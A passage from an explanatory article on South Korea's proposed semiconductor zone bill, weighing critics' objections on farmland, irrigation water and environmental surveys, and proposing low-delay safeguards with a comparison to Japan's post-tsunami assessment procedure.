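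The medical rule changes that the government has described most clearly are outside the zone bill. 김 reported that a treatment using a patient's own cultured immune cells moved from medium to low risk in October, so clinics can offer it without first doing two or three years of clinical research. Research on anonymised medical records will no longer need approval from an ethics board. These reforms appear to apply nationwide, so dropping the zone bill would not stop them.

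The critics are right that the bill relaxes farmland rules. But approval of an ordinary industrial park already counts as permission to convert the farmland inside it, after consultation with the farming authorities. The bill's effect depends on whether it also weakens that consultation or opens the best-protected farmland to development. Neither the government nor the critics have explained this in detail.

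Demand for water may affect more farmers than demand for land. The Naju dam mainly supplies irrigation, and the plan is for the Honam fabs to take 36.5 million tonnes of its water a year, about 40 percent of the reservoir's capacity. Rain refills the reservoir, so farmers may not notice in a wet year, but in a drought there would not be enough water for everyone. 가원 warns that a separate amendment now before the Assembly would give advanced industries priority for water.

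### Safeguards that would cost little time

Environmental groups want the government to reassess all its large development projects and to stop logging and land reclamation in the meantime, according to 한겨레's report on a protest in Seoul on 25 November. That could delay the projects considerably. Most of the specific objections to the zone bill have cheaper answers:

| Objection | Possible safeguard | Likely delay |
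|---|---|---|
| Surveys miss some seasons | Survey the other seasons after approval, with a power to change the project | None at the start |
| Councils have no role | Ask for their published opinion within 30 days, while the two committees review the plan | None |
| Governors cannot restore a rule | Let them suspend an exemption for 60 days while the minister decides | Only if there is a dispute |
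| Companies hide chemical names | Always give them to workers, doctors, inspectors and firefighters | None |
| Farmers lose water | Agree in advance who cuts back in a drought | None |

Japan has tried something like the first of these. After the 2011 tsunami, it let damaged towns replace three assessment documents with one when they rebuilt railways or housing areas. The towns could rely mainly on existing studies and carry out year-round field surveys after the procedure, according to Japan's environment ministry. Residents, local governments and the state still gave their views. But a late survey may find a rare species after construction has begun. Japan also limited the procedure to projects that disaster victims needed to rebuild their lives, which is a much stronger reason for haste than competition in chipmaking.

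Publishing the survey records with the draft would also help, because the Busan case showed that outsiders need to be able to check them. Lim and Lee recommend reviewing regional exemptions after they take effect. This would let the government withdraw those that caused harm without delaying any project at the start.

The Gwangju airfield needs a shortened assessment less than almost any other site. If surveyors start early in 2027, while the base is still operating, they can cover all four seasons before the air force leaves.
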